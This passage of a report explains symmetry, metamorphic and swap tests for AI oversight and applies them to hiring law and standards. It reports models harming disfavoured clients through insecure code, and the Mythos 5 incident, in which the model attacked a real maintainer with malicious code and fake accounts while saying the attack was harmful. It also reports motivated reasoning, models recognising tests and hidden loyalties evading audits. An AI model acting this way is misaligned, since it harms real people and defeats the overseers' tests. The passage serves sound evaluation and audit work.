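- Interference from refusals. R1 often wrote a detailed plan for a Falun Gong request and then refused at the last moment. Training that pushes a model towards refusing may also weaken the answers it does give. In that case, other topics that R1 tends to refuse should have the same effect.
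- Uneven data. R1 may have seen little good code written for clients in Tibet. An equally rare but uncontroversial location, such as Bhutan, should then produce equally poor code.
- Errors by the judge. The judging model was right about 91% of the 85 answers that a person checked. If the name of the group influenced its ratings, removing the name from the code before judging would shrink the difference.
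- An unintended goal of harming these groups. This predicts worse treatment in tasks other than programming, and flaws that would do the client real damage.

CrowdStrike's follow-up examples don't show whether R1 had a goal of harming the client or was just careless. When asked for a website for a Uyghur community, R1 produced one whose administrators' panel was open to anyone. Each time the request was repeated, the site had severe security flaws of some kind, while R1's football fan club sites had milder ones. An open panel would harm the client, but careless programmers leave panels open too. The evidence for a goal would be stronger if R1 found different ways to disadvantage the same group when the task ruled out the first.

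### Paired prompts about politics

AI developers run similar tests on their own models to find political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The two requests in a pair come from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers for equal treatment, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, because the answers themselves should not be identical.

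Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Differences of a few points mean little here. The Claude models ran with standing instructions (a system prompt) to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic also rewards its models for even-handedness in training, so their high scores are weaker evidence about anything beyond that behaviour.

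Grading the pairs requires judgement. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs it regraded, and in a similar exercise human graders agreed 85% of the time. The graders differed most on Llama 4's answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

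OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that measures how well models follow the company's principle of objectivity. The test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, and varies the user's wording from liberal to conservative. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models*, OpenAI looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, reinforcing it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The 30% reduction in bias is relative to earlier OpenAI models, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's scores. OpenAI also found bias in fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers, but that figure depends on how many of the conversations were about politics.

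An uneven pair doesn't necessarily reveal a political aim. If a user asks for the research behind two opposing claims and one has much better support, an accurate model will give unequal answers and shouldn't be marked down for it. Anthropic's overall score also doesn't show which side benefits. A model that treated a third of the pairs unevenly but favoured each side equally often would be inconsistent rather than partisan. Counting how many uneven pairs favour each side and applying the coin-toss test would distinguish the two. Even a consistent lean could come from training data that contains better-written arguments for one side.

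Newer models have since replaced those in both studies.

### The same behaviour towards a real target

The coin agent failed to change course when the coin moved. Researchers have found a more serious fault of this kind in Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 an exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet, and its safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating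 alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. If it had attacked only because of that mistake, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident and simulating every response from the outside world. During long tasks, a model's software replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then ran the model from the edited summary 25 times for each number of statements. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person.

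Mythos 5's answers changed as they should have. After about four added statements, it replied more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. Its behaviour stayed the same, however. With all 16 statements, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, which puts the true rate at 89% or more at 95% confidence. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25.

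The last result makes it unlikely that Mythos 5 overlooked the summary. It usually obeyed a prohibition but did not treat the presence of a real victim as a reason to stop. A swap test here should require different outputs for real and simulated people. A test that expects equal outputs would have passed the model for treating them alike, much as a flip test passes a classifier that relies on a logo in either corner.

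It is less clear whether this amounts to an unintended goal. Completing the exercise was the intended goal, but a limit on how to pursue it seems to be missing. The behaviour was also more than a habit of continuing a plan already under way. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was a practical obstacle. In one run it had considered several routes and found them blocked, and this search for another route is what distinguishes a goal from a habit.

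Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, models argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Some of this asymmetry has a simpler explanation. The maintainer was real, so arguments that the maintainer was real were more likely to be valid. A better test would keep the evidence fixed and change which conclusion helped the model complete its task. The model's beliefs about the maintainer should stay the same, so a shift towards the useful conclusion would be strong evidence of motivated reasoning.

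Other models also showed Mythos 5's mismatch between words and actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in replays even though they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, so the result depended partly on the question.

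### Choosing the right swap

In all these tests, the testers began with a suspicion. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it chose political biases partly because they were easy to anticipate. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how easily a tester could miss the relevant difference. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. Moving the yellow line around the maze would not have revealed this, because colour and shape would have moved together.

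With language models, the number of possible swaps is unlimited. Testing 1,000 organisations against a neutral baseline, with 1,000 answers for each, would take a million answers for a single type of task. The preference might also depend on the task, the language or the user, in which case random prompts would rarely reveal it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that audits of a model's outputs often miss narrow hidden loyalties that researchers have deliberately trained into it.

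### Models that recognise a test

Even the right swap can give the wrong result if the model detects that it is being tested. The test can overstate the danger if the model treats its surroundings as simulated and attacks because it predicts that no one will be hurt. It can also understate the danger, because a model that picks up signs of a conduct test may behave well for that reason.

Järviniemi and colleagues' 100 scenarios show why this matters when comparing models. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it didn't try.

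| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
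| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than Claude Opus 5.5's, since GPT-5.5 might have attacked if that had been easier. But Opus 5.5's record is also hard to interpret, because the newer Claude models raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they would respect their limits, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Their lower attack rates could therefore reflect better values, better recognition of tests, or both, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate these. GPT-6 Astra did attack, but in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. Its attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way.

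A model's claim that it is in a simulation is not good evidence that it is. Mythos 5 made that claim about real people, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that such awareness appeared in 0.76% of the company's real internal traffic. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model claims nothing is real.

More realistic tests are a partial remedy. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built scenarios that none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish from real use, but they still list recognition of tests among the limits of their work. A symmetry test could help measure the problem by giving a model the same task twice, once with signs that it is a test and once without, and comparing its behavior. The version without signs becomes harder to produce as models get better at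 spotting them.

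## How far each kind of test can be relied on in oversight

Symmetry tests take few resources to run, but someone has to investigate what they flag, and many flags turn out to be unimportant. An overseer, who may be a regulator, an outside auditor or a developer's own safety team, has to account for this work when choosing tests.

| | Equivariance test | Metamorphic test | Swap test |
|---|---|---|---|
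| Access needed | Numerical outputs, plus weights and activations for layer-by-layer measures | Permission to run the model, and a way to compare its answers | Permission to run the model, and realistic files to change |
| Certainty of the symmetry | High where rules or geometry fix it | Exact for some relations, doubtful for others, such as rewording | Depends on a norm and on what counts as a qualification |
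| Causes of false alarms | Errors from the transformation itself, searches that stop early, differences too small to matter | Changes that alter the meaning, failure to recognise two answers as equivalent | Sampling noise, too many comparisons, other details that change with the attribute |
| Causes of misses | Errors shared by the whole orbit, rare inputs | Wrong answers that still fit the relation | Bias that works through other details, settings nobody tried |
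| Cost | Low, since a program can generate every version | High for finding relations and checking failures, low for each test | Hundreds of answers or more for each version |
| What a failure shows | At least one output is wrong by half the difference or more | The same if the relation is exact, otherwise a case to inspect | The decision depends on the attribute, which is a fault if the norm holds |

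An equivariance test gives the strongest proof of an error but little evidence of whether the error matters. People can dispute the norm behind a swap test for hiring, but anyone who accepts that norm already has a reason to care when a model fails the test.

Metamorphic tests vary most in reliability, because a poorly chosen relation can cause both false alarms and misses. Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues (2023), in *GENMORPH*, give the example of a program that raises a number k to the power e. A faulty version with a missing line of code returns 2 for 2⁸ and 8 for 2⁷, when the correct answers are 256 and 128. A good relation is that lowering e by 1 must divide the result by k. The faulty program breaks it, since 2 divided by 2 is not 8. A looser relation is that lowering e by 1 must change the result. The faulty program passes that test because 2 and 8 differ, while a correct program fails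 it when k is 1, since every power of 1 is 1.

Finding good relations usually takes an expert. Ayerdi and colleagues built software that searches for them automatically, and tried it on 23 short Java functions. They aimed for no false alarms, because checking them by hand takes a lot of work, and accepted some missed faults. For 18 of the functions, the software found relations that caught more than a fifth of the planted faults. But the search assumes that the program's current behaviour is correct, so a person may still have to check the relations. A search run on a biased hiring model, for example, could produce relations that describe the bias.

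### How many flags are serious

Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor makes 1,000 checks on a model and 5% of them involve a serious fault. Suppose also that the test flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest.

Of 1,000 checks, 50 concern a serious fault. The test flags 40 of these and 190 of the other 950, so about 17% of the auditor's 230 flags are serious. If a follow-up investigation keeps 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, 36 true flags and 19 false ones remain, so about 65% of those left are serious.

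The calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after a test = odds before × (share of serious faults flagged / share of other cases flagged)

The odds start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The test multiplies them by 80/20 = 4, and the follow-up by 90/10 = 9, which gives 36 to 19. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Serious share of flags | Serious share after follow-up |
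|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 65% |
| 1% of checks concern a serious fault | 4% | 27% |
| 20% of checks concern a serious fault | 50% | 90% |
| Test fires on 95% of serious faults | 20% | 69% |
| Test fires on 5% of the rest | 46% | 88% |
| Follow-up keeps half of the false alarms | 17% | 27% |

If serious faults are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than detecting a few more faults. It also helps to test inputs where serious faults are more likely. If 20% of the tested inputs have a serious fault instead of 5%, the same test's flags will be correct about serious faults 50% of the time.

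The follow-up test has to be able to fail for different reasons from the original, so repeating the original may not be enough. In Cho and colleagues' reruns, false alarms caused by a bad change to the input recurred more often than violations in general. If an auditor had kept only the violations that appeared in every run, those false alarms would have made up a larger share of the results.

Passing the test is also evidence that there is no serious fault. In the original example, 770 checks pass and 10 of these miss a serious fault, so a pass lowers the chance of one from 5% to 1.3%. If the model recognised the test and behaved well often enough to halve the detection rate, a pass would lower the chance only to 3.8%.

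Realistic numbers for this calculation are hard to find. Cho and colleagues checked how many violations were real faults, but a real fault need not be serious. Definitions of a false alarm also differ. Ayerdi and colleagues count one only when both outputs are correct, so by their definition an exact symmetry never produces a false alarm, though an overseer could still find that most of the violations don't matter.

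Changes in a failure rate are easier to interpret than the rate itself. Terragni recommends that developers start with five to ten relations suited to their own system and rerun them whenever the model, the prompt or the setting changes. A slightly wrong relation raises false alarms both before and after the change, so a sudden rise in failures is still worth investigating. One relation can generate millions of tests, and Terragni thinks generating them almost certainly costs less than labelling even a fraction of them.

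### An order of work for an auditor

An auditor can save effort by first ruling out the explanations that are easiest to check. The steps below use a model that screens job applications as an example.

1. Establish that the symmetry holds. If the auditor changes a name from John to Mary, the pronouns in a reference letter have to change as well, or the new file will contradict itself. People should read a sample of the changed files before the model does, because a fault in the files will affect every later step.

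2. Measure the noise floor by submitting identical files several times. This is necessary even if the model always picks its most probable word, since Zheng and colleagues note that differences in software and hardware can still change the output.

3. Search for the worst cases. The auditor varies the employer, the job, the quality of the applicants and the share to be accepted, and looks for the largest gap. The largest gap in a search is partly luck. Suppose names make no difference in any of 50 settings, and each measured gap has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The largest gap in favour of one group will still average about 4.5 points. The auditor therefore has to measure the worst settings again with new applications.

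4. Separate the causes. The auditor changes one suspected cause at a time, starting with changes that don't require retraining the model. A large gap from the previous step helps here, because it is easier to see whether it shrinks.

5. Judge whether the effect matters in use. Stockfish's violations mostly disappeared on ordinary positions at the depths players use, so the auditor should repeat the test with real applications and the employer's own settings. Then the gap can be converted into consequences. If a group submits 5,000 applications, a gap of 3 points costs its members 150 interviews.

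An overseer doesn't always have to finish the fourth step before acting. Tracing the cause of a gap may take months, and an employer can stop using the model in the meantime. If two chess evaluations differ by a tenth of a point, it may be more sensible to do the fifth step first and never look for the cause.

### What a failed test leaves open

A failed test doesn't locate the fault or show how to repair it. If an auditor can get evidence from inside the network, it usually narrows down where the fault could be without pinpointing it.

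Terragni distinguishes repairs to the software around a model from repairs to the model itself. Developers can change the prompt, filter the outputs or add other safeguards without knowing why the model failed. In hiring, they could delete names before the model reads an application. The model could then no longer react to the name, but it could still react to a college or club that suggests the same thing. Repairing the model may take further training, which can teach it to pass the test without removing the fault. An overseer can guard against this by holding back some relations and testing the model on them only after the repair.

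The test also doesn't settle what should happen to people the model has already assessed. If the model accepts an application under the name Emily and rejects the same application under the name Lakisha, the employer knows the name made the difference. But someone still has to review the application to find out whether it merits an interview, regardless of the name.

### Metamorphic testing in international standards

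The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a technical report on testing AI systems, *Software and systems engineering* (2020, number 29119-11). It describes the test-oracle problem as the main challenge and has a section on metamorphic testing as one of several methods that need no access to a system's interior. The report offers guidelines and is not a standard that a company can be held to. ISO/IEC still lists it as published.

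A full international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4, *Software and systems engineering* (2021), also includes metamorphic testing among its techniques for designing tests from a specification, alongside older methods such as random testing. It has a measure of coverage for metamorphic testing, meaning how much of the tester's intended target the tests reach.

The newest of these documents, ISO/IEC 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), explains how to apply the software standards to AI. Testers first identify what could go wrong with a system and how bad it would be, then choose techniques to match, including those in 29119-4. This gives them good grounds for using metamorphic tests when the analysis identifies inconsistency as a risk. The document also calls for developers to repeat their tests periodically after release, which suits a fixed set of metamorphic relations.

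In the 2020 report, a "false positive" is a test that reports a pass when the system has failed, and a "false negative" is a test that reports a failure when the system is correct. Ayerdi and colleagues use the terms the other way round, as most statisticians would. The 190 false alarms in the base-rate example would be false negatives in the report's terms, so anyone comparing published rates needs to check which definition applies.

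The documents also define bias differently. The 2020 report defines it as the distance between a model's prediction and "a desired fair prediction", and the 2025 document as a "systematic difference in treatment". A swap test can measure a difference in treatment directly, but it can measure the distance from a fair prediction only if someone first decides what the fair prediction is.

### New York City's hiring law

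Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers in New York City to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias each year and to publish a summary of the results. It does not require swap tests. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

The details are in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An auditor must calculate the share of applicants the tool selects in each category of sex and race or ethnicity, and in each combination of the two. Dividing each share by the highest one gives the impact ratio:

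impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category

In one of the rule's examples, a tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median for all applicants.

These ratios compare outcomes for different people, so they can hide an effect that a swap test would detect. Suppose a tool would select 52% of one group and 40% of another based on the contents of their applications alone, but it also favours names from the second group, which raises that group's selection rate by 12 percentage points. Both groups then have a selection rate of 52% and an impact ratio of 1.00. Swapping the names would reveal the 12-point preference.

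The rule also makes it hard to replace the ratios with a swap test. An audit must use data from real applicants, and an employer may rely on other test data only when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit. A swap test always involves files that nobody submitted. But the rule sets only a minimum, so an auditor may add a swap test to the ratios.

The required calculations don't include a margin of error, although some categories may be tiny. In one of the rule's examples, 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.33. If two more had scored above it and nothing else had changed, the ratio would have been 0.56.

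Published audits are scarce. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study in which students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website. Of 267 employers with open jobs covered by the law, 14 had posted an audit. The other 253 did not necessarily break the law, because the law applies only to tools that largely determine a decision, and some employers may not use one. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116.

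Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit and criticised its handling of complaints and its compliance reviews. Enforcement may be getting stronger. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's advice to clients from November, reports that the department responsible has gained money, staff and a new data analysis division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

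### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on the developers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, but doesn't prescribe a particular symmetry test. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and a developer could use metamorphic or swap tests as evidence of that. Article 10 requires developers to examine their datasets for biases that are likely to lead to discrimination. A swap test can't meet this requirement, because it measures the finished model's behavior rather than examining the data. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.
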